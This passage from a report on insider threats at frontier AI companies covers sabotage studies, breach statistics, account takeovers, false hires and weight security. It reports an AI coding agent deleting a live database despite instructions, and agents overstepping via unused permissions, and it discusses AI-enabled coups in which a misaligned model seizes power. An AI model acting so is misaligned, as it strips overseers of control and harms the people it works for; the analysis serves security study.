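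The best-known research on sabotage by insiders comes from the CERT program at Carnegie Mellon University, which studied 49 cases from 1996 to 2002 with the US Secret Service. *The "Big Picture" of Insider IT Sabotage Across U.S. Critical Infrastructures* (Moore, Cappelli and Trzeciak, 2008) reports that 92% of these insiders attacked after a bad event at work, such as a dismissal, a demotion or a dispute, and that 84% wanted revenge. Most held technical jobs (86%), and their employers had trusted nearly all of them with a lot, giving 90% administrator or other privileged access when they were hired.

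Moore and colleagues examined 30 of the cases more closely and found a common sequence. Typically, an insider expected something, such as the freedom to run a system as he liked, and became resentful and behaved badly when a manager disappointed him. The organization's reprimand could make the resentment worse. In 75% of these cases, the insider then set up or used a way into the system that managers didn't know about. Many did so before losing their jobs and attacked afterward.

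There were usually warning signs. Supervisors or coworkers had noticed worrying behavior in 97% of the 30 cases, and the U.S. Secret Service's *Secret Service and CERT Release Report Analyzing Acts of Insider Sabotage* (2005) reports unusual behavior at work in 80% of all 49. But investigators looking back can find odd behavior in many people's records, and the study did not count employees who behaved oddly and harmed nobody.

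The researchers also chose cases in which the insider's main aim was to do damage, so it's unsurprising that most of the insiders wanted revenge. Schneier pointed out in *Insider Threats* that the study could include only attacks that someone had noticed, and that disruption is far easier to notice than theft. Moore and colleagues warn against generalizing from their comparison of cases.

A larger CERT collection covers about 1,100 US cases of fraud, theft of intellectual property, sabotage and misuse, mostly from federal criminal courts. The Software Engineering Institute's *Malicious Insiders by Motive, Collusion, Recruitment, and Disgruntlement* (2019) found signs of disgruntlement in only 51 insiders (4.6%), but two thirds of them committed sabotage. A grievance is therefore a stronger sign of sabotage risk than of theft risk. In the same collection, 11.5% of the insiders worked with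 at least one other insider. This is a reason for caution about two-person rules, because the earlier calculation that such a rule makes betrayal very unlikely assumed that the two people decide independently.

### Money at AI companies

Money is the best-documented motive for betrayal at AI companies. Linwei Ding copied Google's files while he was building a career at Chinese startups. xAI alleges that Xuechen Li took files as he was leaving for a competitor, even though he had already made millions from his shares.

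Competitors can also legally outbid most spy agencies. In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, claimed that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Ames, one of the best-paid spies in American history, received an estimated $2.7 million from Moscow. Herbig found that 68% of the latest group received nothing, often because the authorities caught them first. A researcher who only wants to be rich has little reason to steal, since changing jobs pays better and carries no risk of prison. But a researcher who changes jobs still takes their knowledge to the competitor, and one who expects a higher offer for bringing files may be tempted to copy them.

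Equity should make employees more careful, because a scandal lowers the value of their shares, but that effect weakens once they sell their shares. A public offering lets many employees sell within months, and some of them will then have less to lose from dismissal.

The closest comparison outside AI is the case of Ahmad Abouammo, who managed Twitter's media partnerships in the Middle East. His job brought him into contact with Saudi officials, and an aide to the crown prince gave him a luxury watch and later paid him at least $200,000. In return, Abouammo looked up private details of accounts that criticized the Saudi government. A judge sentenced him to three and a half years in prison.

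The sums were small for a government and hardly life-changing for a technology worker in San Francisco. The recruiter could start with gifts to someone whose job already required good relations with him, so he didn't need to find an engineer in debt. AI companies also have staff who manage relations with governments and other large customers. Abouammo could do serious harm only because his ordinary permissions let him look up users who had nothing to do with his job. There is no evidence that an employee of a frontier AI developer has accepted a similar payment, although prosecutors say a Saudi royal repeatedly tried to recruit the OpenAI engineer Abdulrahman Alfozan.

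### Ideology at AI companies

AI companies employ people with unusually strong beliefs about their own product. CBS News reports that Anthropic warned investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". An employee who believes this and comes to think the company is being reckless might feel justified in sabotaging a training run. Someone who believes a few companies shouldn't control such a technology might release the weights. Another who believes that delay leads to deaths might evade safety rules.

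All three are conjecture. The known ideological acts at frontier developers are disclosures, mostly by people who wanted more caution. In March 2023 someone posted the weights of LLaMA, which Meta was sharing with approved researchers, on 4chan. Nobody has publicly established who did it or why. Strong beliefs can also protect a company, because someone who fears advanced AI has a good reason not to give a stranger a copy.

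### Coercion and foreign pressure

Coercion looks like the weakest of the four motives in the historical data. It was the main motive for only five of the 209 people Herbig studied, and all five began spying before 1980. Burkett explains that CIA training discourages coercion because people who spy under threat become resentful, do as little as they can, and may turn on the officer who runs them.

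Other governments may make different choices about coercion, so the American record may be a poor guide. AI developers hire from all over the world, and some employees have parents or siblings living under governments that punish families. Anthropic told investors in a filing that outsiders could pressure its employees into sharing sensitive data. CBS's account of the filing does not mention relatives, so the link to families is an inference, though an obvious one. No public case at a frontier AI developer is known to have involved a threat to an employee's family.

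A loyal, honest employee with relatives abroad may receive a threat and hide it, perhaps for fear of losing a job or a visa. Even without a threat, employees often seem to hide approaches. For MITRE's *Economic Espionage*, researchers sent employees three messages modeled on those of real foreign recruiters, each more blatant than the last. At most 39% of the employees reported them. If the same were true at an AI company, its security team would not hear of most first approaches.

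### Ego and grievance

Ambition is common at AI companies but hard to separate from the desire for money. Ding wanted to run a company, which would have brought him both status and wealth. A case at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, is a clearer example of grievance. In October 2024 the company said it had dismissed an intern for deliberately interfering with the training of an AI model, and it later sued him for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. Unconfirmed Chinese press reports blamed a dispute over computing resources, which would fit the CERT sequence of a disappointed expectation followed by sabotage.

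Such resentment has many possible sources at frontier developers. Researchers compete for computing time and credit, and managers cancel projects that people have worked on for years. CERT's findings suggest that the riskiest time is around a dismissal, since 59% of the saboteurs in the 49 cases were already former employees. A company can cut off access before it tells someone they are losing their job, but this does little about resentment among the remaining colleagues, which was the concern that the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 raised in their letter.

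### Do high pay and a shared mission lower the risk?

Defenders of the claim might argue that frontier AI staff are very unlike the typical spy because they are rich, in demand and committed to the company's goals. High pay probably removes one common pressure, debt, but money was the main motive for only 37% of Herbig's latest group. If high pay prevented all of those betrayals and changed nothing else, the 41% yearly chance of betrayal in the earlier example of a 5,300-person staff would fall to about 28%. High pay is also unlikely to prevent them all, because people without debts can still be greedy. Acquaintances described 36 of the 209 as greedy or wanting money.

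Employees who believe in a company's mission may protect its work better than people who are there only for the salary. But employees who joined for the mission can feel betrayed when the company departs from it, which gives them both an ideological motive and a grievance. High pay doesn't help with either. The case for trusting insiders is therefore strongest when the risk is theft by someone who needs money, and weakest when it is a leak or sabotage by someone who thinks the company has departed from its mission.

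### Leaders as insiders

So far this section has treated the company as the victim, but its leaders are insiders too. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to take over a country. It lists the leaders of frontier AI projects among the people most likely to try, along with heads of state and military officials.

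Davidson and colleagues start from the fact that even dictators need other people. Soldiers have to fight and civil servants have to carry out orders, and both can refuse. AI that outperforms the best human experts at weapons development, strategic planning and hacking could do much of that work instead. They identify three dangers. An institution's leaders could build an AI workforce that is loyal only to them. Someone could give models secret loyalties that are hard to detect. A few people could keep the most powerful AI abilities to themselves.

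Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research describe a similar scenario that could start without a plot. A company uses its internal models to automate its own research, pulls far ahead without outsiders noticing, and gains enough economic power to escape democratic control.

Both scenarios strengthen METR's objection that having few users is itself a problem. Davidson and colleagues therefore want developers to share their strongest systems with several outside parties, audit models for secret loyalties, and enforce rules against misuse by their own leaders.

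Skeptics can object that the scenarios depend on AI abilities far beyond writing code or finding software flaws. A company has no army, its competitors may have models nearly as good, and its government could cut off its electricity. Secrecy would also be difficult, because people at these companies already talk readily to reporters. Sharing the system with more outside parties also adds people who might steal or misuse it.

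Leaders still depend on their staff, as events at OpenAI showed in November 2023. After the board dismissed Altman, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. People who believe the coup scenario see this as worrying evidence that a board could not hold a chief executive to account, while skeptics are reassured that the employees had the deciding power and could also use it against a leader. That power shrinks as AI agents take over the employees' work.

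If plotters replaced people with AI agents, a misaligned model could take power for itself. A commenter on the LessWrong post of *AI-enabled coups* pointed out that anyone attempting such a coup would have to trust the AI to seize power and could not easily use people to control it.

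## Incident statistics on mistakes and carelessness

The insiders in the previous section knowingly broke their employer's trust. Companies record more incidents in which an insider meant no harm, such as when an employee emails a file to the wrong person, and most of the people responsible for these are honest.

### What the main sources count

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) uses data from nearly a hundred organizations, including police forces, forensic firms and insurers. It covers more than 31,000 security incidents from the year to October 2025, of which more than 22,000 were confirmed breaches, meaning that data reached someone not authorized to have it. Insiders, including contractors and interns, played a part in 12% of the breaches. Verizon counts former employees as outsiders, so most of the saboteurs in the CERT study would not be in that 12%. It also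 counts a thief with a stolen password as an outsider.

The Ponemon Institute's *2026 Cost of Insider Risks* (2026) covers 7,490 incidents at 354 organizations, based on interviews with 8,750 IT and security staff. DTEX, which sells insider-risk software, paid for the study. An incident counts if it damages an organization's core data, networks or systems. Unlike Verizon, the institute includes outsiders who use an employee's stolen credentials.

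Organizations must report personal data breaches to the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The ICO received 3,600 reports in the last quarter of 2025, of which 77% were "non-cyber", according to ThreatCluster's *Rising Data Breach Trends Highlight Cybersecurity Challenges*. The non-cyber class includes stolen paperwork as well as human error, as Mitchell (2026) explains in *Paper data breaches in UK hit 11,141 over five years*, though people often read it as a figure for human error alone. The cyber and non-cyber classes also don't separate insiders from outsiders. In 2023 the most common type of breach was an email to the wrong recipient (1,744 cases), followed by unauthorized access (1,267), according to Beyond Encryption, a security company. Unauthorized access could mean a hacker or a nosy employee.

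| Source | Error or negligence | Malice or misuse | Stolen credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verizon, 2026 | 1,750 breaches (8%) | 766 breaches (3%) | At some stage in 39% of the remaining breaches |
| Ponemon Institute, 2026 | 53% | 27% | 20% |
| Ponemon Institute, earlier edition from IBM | 63% | 23% | 14% |
| ICO, last quarter of 2025 | No separate figure | No separate figure | No separate figure |

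### Why the shares disagree

The sources classify the same behavior differently. Some employees knowingly break a rule without wanting to hurt anyone. Verizon counts this as misuse and gives the example of someone who emails company data to a personal account to work from home. Convenience was the motive in 60% of the misuse breaches in its data. The Ponemon Institute counts a failure to follow data policies as negligence.

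If convenience explained 60% of all 766 misuse breaches, about 460 of them would count as careless rather than malicious. Careless breaches in Verizon's data would then outnumber malicious ones by about 7 to 1, instead of 2.3 to 1. However, the 60% may come from a small number of cases, because Verizon could identify the insider's type of job in only 89 of the 766.

Verizon's most quoted figure is that 62% of breaches involved a "human element". This covers any breach in which someone unintentionally did something the attack needed, so it includes both mistakes and cases where a criminal deceived someone. In the previous edition, Verizon's *2025 DBIR* (2025), the figure was 60%. DomainTools, a security firm, reproduces the breakdown: credential abuse appeared in 32% of breaches, social engineering such as phishing in 23%, errors in 14% and contact with malicious software in 7%. The categories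 overlap, so they add up to more than 60%. Errors were present in fewer than one in four of the "human element" breaches.

None of the samples is random, and Verizon calls its own a convenience sample. The share of breaches due to errors fell from 25% in its 2024 edition to 12% in 2025 and 8% in 2026. Changes in the sample probably explain at least part of the drop. Verizon's contributors change from year to year, and for the latest edition it collected more ransomware and extortion cases in bulk, which makes every other kind of breach look rarer. Misuse also fell, from 8% to 7% and then 3%, but errors caused a larger share of breaches than misuse in all three editions.

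The Ponemon Institute studied only organizations that had had a serious insider incident, so its data can't show how common such incidents are. Its averages are also hard to reconcile with its totals. It reports averages of 13.8 negligent, 6.3 malicious and 5.3 credential-theft incidents per organization, which add up to 25.4, but its total of 7,490 incidents across 354 organizations works out to 21.2 each.

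DTEX, which sponsored Ponemon Institute's *2026 Cost of Insider Risks Global Report* (2026), also has a commercial interest in the results. According to the page promoting the study, companies with an insider-risk program avoid seven incidents and save $8.2 million. DTEX sells such programs, so it gains from a high total cost. It has less obvious reason to favor a particular split between negligence and malice, so the split is probably more reliable than the dollar figures.

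Differences in detection could matter more than any of this. Malicious insiders hide their actions and use access that looks legitimate, while careless insiders don't cover their tracks, and outsiders often find their mistakes. Verizon notes that security researchers discover most misconfigured data stores. If companies noticed malicious incidents only half as often as careless ones, the true numbers of each in the Ponemon data would be about equal.

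In every source that separates the two, insiders' recorded mistakes outnumber their recorded malicious acts, usually by two or three to one. The ICO's figures are consistent with this but can't be used to test it. Mistakes probably outnumber malicious acts in reality too, since many of Verizon's "misuse" cases were people taking shortcuts, but companies would need to detect malice much better to confirm it.

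None of the sources gives a rate per employee, so p in the earlier calculations is still unknown. They do show that even perfect vetting might achieve little. In the earlier example, a staff of 5,300 had a 41% yearly chance of at least one betrayal. If careless incidents are twice as common as betrayals, the yearly chance of at least one careless incident is 65%, and the chance of at least one incident of either kind is 80%. Removing every malicious employee would lower the yearly chance of an incident from 80% to 65%.

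### Most mistakes are small, but some are not

A defender can accept these figures and reply that most mistakes do little damage. Guernsey's data protection regulator classed as high-risk only four of the 49 breach reports it received in the second quarter of 2026, according to ODPA's *Total breaches down in second quarter of 2026* (2026). Harm can also grow faster than the number of breaches. On the Isle of Man, reported breaches rose by about a third in a year, from 152 to 200, while the number of people affected rose more than sixfold, from 4,918 to 31,600. The regulator attributed the rise to cyber incidents, according to Isle of Man Today. Unlike a careless insider, who damages whatever they happen to be working on, a malicious one can choose the most damaging target.

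By the Ponemon Institute's figures, malicious incidents cost employers about as much on average ($742,125) as negligent ones ($747,107). These figures cover spending on work such as investigation and containment, plus the employer's own disruption. They mostly leave out harm to other people, and an average is a poor guide to rare disasters.

Mistakes can also be disastrous. In 2022 a UK Ministry of Defence official, who had authorized access and was trying to do his job, emailed a spreadsheet outside the government's secure systems. This exposed the details of nearly 19,000 Afghans who had applied to move to Britain. Many of them feared reprisals from the Taliban, and the government later brought thousands of people to Britain in secret. The law firm Slaughter and May uses the case to argue that such breaches often harm individuals more than cyberattacks do.

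Breach statistics also miss mistakes that expose no data. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty software update that grounded planes around the world. Verizon calls it an innocent mistake and accepts that its incident counts understate the damage. The equivalent at an AI company might be an engineer's error that corrupts a training run or disables a safety filter without exposing any data.

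### Anthropic's errors in March 2026

On March 26, 2026, when Anthropic's staff were already using Mythos Preview, Fortune (2026) reported that a draft blog post about the model was open to the public. It was among nearly 3,000 unpublished files linked to the company's blog. The system made every uploaded file public unless somebody set it to private, and according to Fortune, the company appeared to have forgotten to restrict some of them. Anthropic closed public access after the magazine told it about the problem, and blamed "human error in the CMS configuration", meaning the settings of its website software. Morris, in *Anthropic Security Lapse Exposes Unreleased AI Model Details*, reports that Anthropic said customer data, AI systems and infrastructure were not involved.

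Days later the company accidentally published around 500,000 lines of source code in a release of Claude Code, its programming tool. Fortune quotes a spokesperson who called this "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach" and said it had exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials.

Neither error released model weights or gave outsiders access to Mythos. But the draft described a model with unprecedented cybersecurity risks, so potential thieves could learn from it that Anthropic had something worth stealing. It isn't publicly known whether anyone besides journalists and researchers copied the files.

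Two errors are too few to give a rate, and outsiders are most likely to hear about errors of this kind because they put something on the internet. They still count against the idea that skilled, carefully chosen staff will keep an unreleased model's secrets. A forgotten setting was enough to cause a leak without any motive, and people who are skilled at building AI models can forget settings too.

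Technical staff may cause more than their share of damage. In Verizon's data, developers and system administrators are among the people who most often make the errors behind breaches, along with ordinary users, although most organizations have far more ordinary users. Verizon points out that developers and administrators tend to have access to more data, so their mistakes could do more harm. Most users of an internal AI model are likely to be technical staff like these.

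### Careless delegation to AI agents

An ordinary mistake often does no harm until something else happens. Anthropic's draft sat in the public store until someone looked for it, and with more luck the company might have noticed first. But when an employee gives a task to an AI agent, the mistake may be in the instruction or the permissions, and the agent can act on it within seconds. In 2026, for example, misconfigured tests let models reach real companies' systems.

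Suppose an engineer tells an agent to free up storage by deleting old training files. A human colleague might know that the safety team still needs the files from a failed run last month, or might think to ask. The agent has to decide what "old" means, and may delete those files. It would have done roughly what it was asked, and the mistake would be the engineer's incomplete instruction.

Engineers also often hold permissions they never use. Verizon considers it almost impossible to choose the minimum each person needs under normal time pressure in complex cloud systems. In its data, outside suppliers took almost eight months to fix half of their weak passwords and excessive permissions. An unused permission does no harm while an honest engineer leaves it alone, but an agent running under the engineer's account can use it as soon as that seems helpful for finishing the task.

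In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, reported that an agent made by the coding company Replit had deleted his live database after he told it to make no changes. Replit's chief executive apologized and said the company would separate live databases from development databases. The agent caused the damage by ignoring the instruction, but it could do so only because it had permission to change live data.

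Agents also weaken the defender's point that a careless insider does damage only at random. A person who types the wrong command often gets an error message and stops. An agent given a badly described goal may try another route, so it can carry the mistake further than the person would have. The mistake can also repeat many times if colleagues reuse the instruction.

It is hard to tell from existing statistics how often this happens. Verizon sorts those responsible for a breach into outsiders, insiders and business partners, with no category for a company's own AI agent. In a Sophos survey of 5,000 IT and security leaders, 71% said their organization had suffered a breach involving accounts or credentials in the previous year. Security Management (2026) links the findings to lax management of AI agents and other software accounts. But the 71% also includes breaches involving human accounts,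 so it doesn't measure how much of the problem is due to agents. Sophos also has a commercial interest in the findings because it sells security products.

Verizon attributes 60% of misuse to convenience, which may be the best available guide to how staff will treat agents. An employee can turn off the prompt that asks a person to approve each command, or give the agent a key with full access because creating a limited one takes an hour. Loyal, hardworking employees may take these shortcuts to get more done for the company.

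Companies can place tighter controls on agents, such as a narrow account for each one, a rule that a person must approve any deletion, and backups the agent cannot reach. These measures would prevent many of the accidents described here. But they work by limiting what even trustworthy staff can delegate, and employees in a hurry will be the first to ask for exceptions.

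## Break-ins through staff accounts and false hires

Outsiders can also act through an honest employee's account, because whoever controls it has all the access the company gave its owner. They get that control in four main ways:

- They deceive an employee into giving up a password or approving a login.
- They use credentials that have already leaked, or a flaw in the sign-in system, without ever dealing with the employee.
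- They go through a supplier whose software or staff can already reach the developer's systems.
- They apply for a job under a false identity, and the company gives them an account.

Vetting can help against a false applicant, and expertise may help staff spot a deception, but neither helps against an attack that bypasses the employee. Logs kept for accountability can even mislead investigators, because they will show the name of the account's owner rather than the attacker's.

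### Two intrusions without permission

In early 2023 someone broke into OpenAI's internal messages and took details about its GPT-4 model. OpenAI told Reuters (via NDTV) that the hacker reached only Slack channels open to the whole company. The New York Times revealed the break-in in July 2024. It reported that executives had told employees in April 2023 but not the public or the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

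The published accounts don't explain how the hacker got in. OpenAI's reply suggests the damage was limited, since staff presumably kept the most sensitive material out of company-wide channels. But it also means any employee's account would have given access to the same messages.

The other case involved an unreleased model, Mythos Preview. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on April 21 that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using it regularly. They got access on the day Anthropic announced that it would let a limited number of companies test the model. Bloomberg relied on one anonymous person and on documents. The group also gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*.

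One member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor and had genuine credentials. The group guessed the model's online location from Anthropic's naming habits, which it knew partly from data hackers had stolen from Mercor, a company that recruits people to give feedback on AI models. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* traces the theft at Mercor to another outside product, an open-source tool. No Anthropic employee is known to have been involved.

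Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no evidence that the access went beyond the contractor's environment or affected its core systems. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that the group built simple websites with the model and did not use it for cyberattacks. Bloomberg's source also claimed that the group could use other unreleased Anthropic models, but nobody has publicly confirmed that.

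Anthropic later said that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to get a software key. This is probably the same episode, since both accounts involve about two weeks of unauthorized use of Mythos Preview. If so, this was partly insider misuse. A contractor with authorized access seems to have let in unvetted people. Anthropic was lucky that they showed restraint, because the model could write working attacks on common software.

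*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, who thought a leak was nearly inevitable because thousands of people probably had access to the model at the 40 or so companies testing it. He also said China must already have got in, which is a guess. Lindner is right that a leak becomes more likely as more people have access, but this one came through a contractor, not one of the 40 companies.

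### Two demonstrations by security researchers

On July 25, 2026, three researchers from Hacktron AI, a security startup, took over the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees. They started from OpenAI's public help forum, which another company hosts (Jaiswal, Pedhapati and Maini, *Hacking OpenAI*, 2026). A flaw in the forum's software and a fault in OpenAI's sign-in system together exposed the account of anyone who logged in there. One employee had connected Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to the company's code, so that account led the researchers to OpenAI's monorepo, its shared code repository.

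The researchers proposed one harmless change to the code as proof, then stopped. According to Plumb's *Monorepos make coding agents more useful* (2026), they did not read the source code or test how much further they could go. The effort took less than 72 hours, and they used Anthropic's Claude models to help find the flaws. Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026) puts their spending on AI at under $3,000.

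OpenAI confirmed a fix about 14 hours after the first report and paid the researchers $6,500 under its bug bounty program. It told them that the program's rules excluded testing the forum and that the payment was only for the fault on OpenAI's side. The researchers praised OpenAI's fast response. But some other independent researchers told Frenkel, Volz and Freedman (2026), in *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, that they had found bugs that let them view employees' internal communications, and that the company at first disregarded them. OpenAI says it acts promptly on reported issues.

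In early October 2026 Cathedral Systems told Anthropic that it had entered the company's internal systems. Former staff of DOGE, the US government's cost-cutting office, had founded Cathedral months earlier. Its researchers tried to break in directly for several days and failed, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*. They then used AI agents to target business software Anthropic buys from other companies, and the agents found a way in within 12 hours. Cathedral reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages in which staff discussed the company's most advanced models.

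Anthropic confirmed access to a "limited set" of sales, human resources and IT systems, which held contact details for some customers and partners and basic account records. It said Cathedral had not reached source code, model weights or customers' conversations with Claude. It also said that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it shut off the access the same day. Inc. Russia reports that Anthropic found no sign of anyone else using the flaws and turned the affected services back on only after the suppliers confirmed repairs.

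The two companies disagree about how serious this was. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national security consequences and of breaking the bounty program's rules by not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral said it had kept its access to data to a minimum. Each has a motive to favor its own account, because Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and Cathedral sells security services to the government. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, had less obvious reason to take either side. He reviewed the findings for The Washington Post and thought Cathedral had found "something big" and that Anthropic could have done much better.

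Both break-ins were demonstrations, so they show what a small team could do, not how often criminals or spies succeed. They may also overstate the danger a little, because a company that finds a frightening flaw gets publicity. OpenAI later hired both firms. TechRadar's *'Traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient'* reports that OpenAI brought in Cathedral to test its AI infrastructure and promised to quadruple its rewards for critical findings. Zhang, in *Partnering with OpenAI*, writes that Hacktron will focus on connections with other companies' services.

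### How close the intruders came to the models

None of the four intrusions is known to have exposed model weights. Infobae's explanation is that each AI developer is effectively two companies, one that builds the model under heavy protection and one that pays salaries and chats on Slack using ordinary business tools. On this view, intruders keep getting into the second company, where an employee's access gives them little that is dangerous.

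That is the most reassuring reading of these cases, and the evidence partly supports it. But Hacktron chose to stop, and Cathedral says it held back, so neither tested the protection around the weights. The Mythos group didn't need the weights, because an ordinary connection to the model was enough to use its abilities. A foreign competitor might also learn a good deal from Slack messages about models that nobody outside has seen.

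### Applicants who are not who they claim to be

The best-documented false hires work for North Korea. The US Department of Justice has described the usual scheme in a series of prosecutions. A worker abroad applies for a remote job with a stolen or invented identity, and a helper in the United States receives the company's laptop so that the worker appears to be in the country. In June 2025 the department announced that such workers had used the identities of more than 80 Americans to get jobs at more than 100 US companies. In one case, a conspirator gained access to export-controlled data at a California defense contractor that develops AI-powered equipment.

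In July 2025 a judge sentenced Christina Chapman, an Arizona woman who had run one of these schemes from her home, to eight and a half years in prison. She had helped North Korean workers get jobs at 309 US businesses, including a Silicon Valley technology company, and the scheme brought in more than $17 million.

Most of these workers seem to want wages, which help fund the North Korean government, so the official record mainly describes fraud. The FBI has warned that some workers also steal company data and demand a ransom for it. But a spy could get a job in the same way, and the record shows that many ordinary hiring checks fail.

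In 2024, KnowBe4, a company that trains other firms' staff in security, reported that it had hired an impostor as a software engineer for its internal AI team. He had passed four video interviews and a background check, which came back clean because he was using a real American's identity. KnowBe4 caught him when his new work computer began loading malicious software, and it said he had taken no data.

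AI also makes the deception easier. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that North Korean workers, some of whom could barely write code without Claude, had used it to pass technical interviews and then to do the job. Remote coding tests may therefore measure the skill of an applicant's AI model instead of the applicant's own.

No frontier developer is publicly known to have hired a North Korean worker under a false identity. CBS News found a warning about false applicants in Anthropic's filing, but it described only a possible threat. Research jobs at these companies are probably harder to get this way, since candidates face many interviews with specialists and the work is often in an office. Contractors are a more likely weak point if outside vendors recruit them for remote work without meeting them. Anthropic's 50,000 contractors with unfiltered access came through outside vendors, so those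 vendors' identity checks matter more than Anthropic's own.

### How much the number of accounts matters

The earlier formula for betrayal also works for stolen accounts if q, the yearly chance that an outsider takes over any one account, replaces p. If q were, for illustration, 1 in 1,000, the chance of an outsider taking over at least one of 5,300 accounts in a year would be 99.5%, even if every employee were honest. For the 20 accounts that can copy the weights, it would be 2%.

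Having few users does reduce this risk, for a reason unrelated to trust. A team of 20 careless people with ordinary passwords may be harder to break into than 5,300 careful ones. But attackers choose their targets, and if they spend all their effort on the 20 people with the most valuable access, q for that group will be far higher than the average.

The formula also assumes that outsiders take over accounts one at a time. Hacktron's method simultaneously exposed every employee who used the forum, so hiring fewer people would have made little difference to whether it worked. How much the most powerful exposed account could reach mattered more. In Cathedral's case, the important factor was the number of connected products. If a developer connects 100 outside products to its systems, and each has a 1% yearly chance of letting an attacker in (invented figures), the chance of at least one break-in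 in a year is 63%.

### What hardware keys and compartments change

A hardware key is a small device needed to log in, and it works only with the genuine website. An employee who falls for a fake login page can give away a password but not the key. In 2022 attackers sent fake login messages to at least 76 employees of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company. Three entered their passwords, but the attackers could not log in because Cloudflare required hardware keys. Google said in 2018 that none of its more than 85,000 employees had lost a work account to this kind of deception since it began requiring keys in early 2017.

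These reports come from the companies themselves, but they are good evidence that the right device protects honest people from their mistakes better than careful hiring does. If security keys cut q, the yearly chance that a given account is taken over, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, the yearly chance of at least one takeover falls from 99.5% to 41% among 5,300 accounts, and to 0.2% among the 20.

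Security keys would probably have done little to stop the 2026 cases. Hacktron used a fault in the sign-in system, Cathedral used flaws in suppliers' software, and the Mythos group included someone with genuine credentials. Keys also do little against a false hire, because the company issues one along with the laptop.

In each of these cases, compartments limit what an intruder gets. Plumb points out that a stolen account is harder to contain when a company keeps its code in a monorepo. She also urges companies to distinguish what a coding agent can read from what it can change. Hacktron's researchers could propose a change, but that doesn't prove that OpenAI would have accepted a harmful one.

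AI assistants can undo the protection that separate permissions provide. If an employee has separate permissions for email, Slack and code but connects all three to one assistant, anyone who takes over the assistant's account can reach all of them. The Hacktron researchers gave this as the reason that "the scope of what we could theoretically access was huge". OpenAI now uses its own models to search for excessive permissions and unintended connections between its systems, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026).

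### RAND's security levels

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) gave the industry five security levels for describing how well a developer protects its models. Each level is based on the strongest attacker that a system could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers the system can probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted efforts |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
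| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state-level hacking organizations |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the best of those organizations |

No newer scale appears to have replaced it. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a post written in the months after the Mythos episode, still uses these levels and puts frontier developers at roughly level 3. If that is right, a foreign intelligence service could probably steal a model from them. The estimate is one specialist's judgment, though, and the post notes that Anthropic had already adopted some measures close to level 4, such as letting only approved programs run and limiting how much data can leave its network.

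The post proposes stronger security for any internal model that is riskier than the company's best public one. That would cover helpful-only models and models that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave. The trusted-insider argument instead tends to justify fewer safeguards for internal models, on the grounds that their users are reliable. A company can do both by removing a model's refusals while tightening controls on the people and machines that can access it.

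RAND's scale is dated in one respect, because it ranks attackers largely by their resources and AI now lets small groups do work that used to require large ones. Three people with a few thousand dollars' worth of AI reached OpenAI's code repository, and a startup a few months old reached Anthropic's Slack. An unnamed senior US official told The Washington Post that if such a new company could do this, Chinese organizations would have little difficulty. But neither startup attacked the systems that store model weights, so their success doesn't prove that those systems fall short of level 3.

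Anthropic told investors that it had delayed the first stage of training a new frontier model for more than a month while it strengthened its protections against theft of its weights, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures*. It also warned that such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors.

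## Experiments on whether expertise makes misuse worse

Someone who steals an employee's account gets their access but not their skill. In the trusted-insider argument, that skill is a protection, but it is just as useful to an employee who wants to cause harm. Experiments on how much AI helps novices and experts can show whether skill is likely to do more to prevent harm or to enable it.

### Two readings of expertise

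Expertise can help a malicious insider, although the argument for trusting insiders is that experts make fewer mistakes and understand the dangers. An expert can correct a model's mistakes that would defeat a beginner, and may know what the company's monitoring misses. If Bruce Ivins sent the anthrax letters, his expertise was part of what made him dangerous. An expert at an AI company may also be able to use a helpful-only model. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* defines an insider's means as the person's own skills and resources combined with the uplift from internal models. Uplift is how much better someone does with a model than without it.

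Expertise can reduce the harm caused by honest staff while increasing the harm caused by malicious staff. The size of that increase depends on how much AI adds to what an expert could already do.

### Novices in a laboratory

The largest public trial of AI help in a physical biology laboratory tested novices. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), 153 people, mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience, worked alone for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Their five tasks together imitated the work of producing a virus, using a virus that doesn't cause disease. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and leading AI models without safety filters, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

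The main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) did so, which was not a significant difference. The group with AI did better at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but that difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

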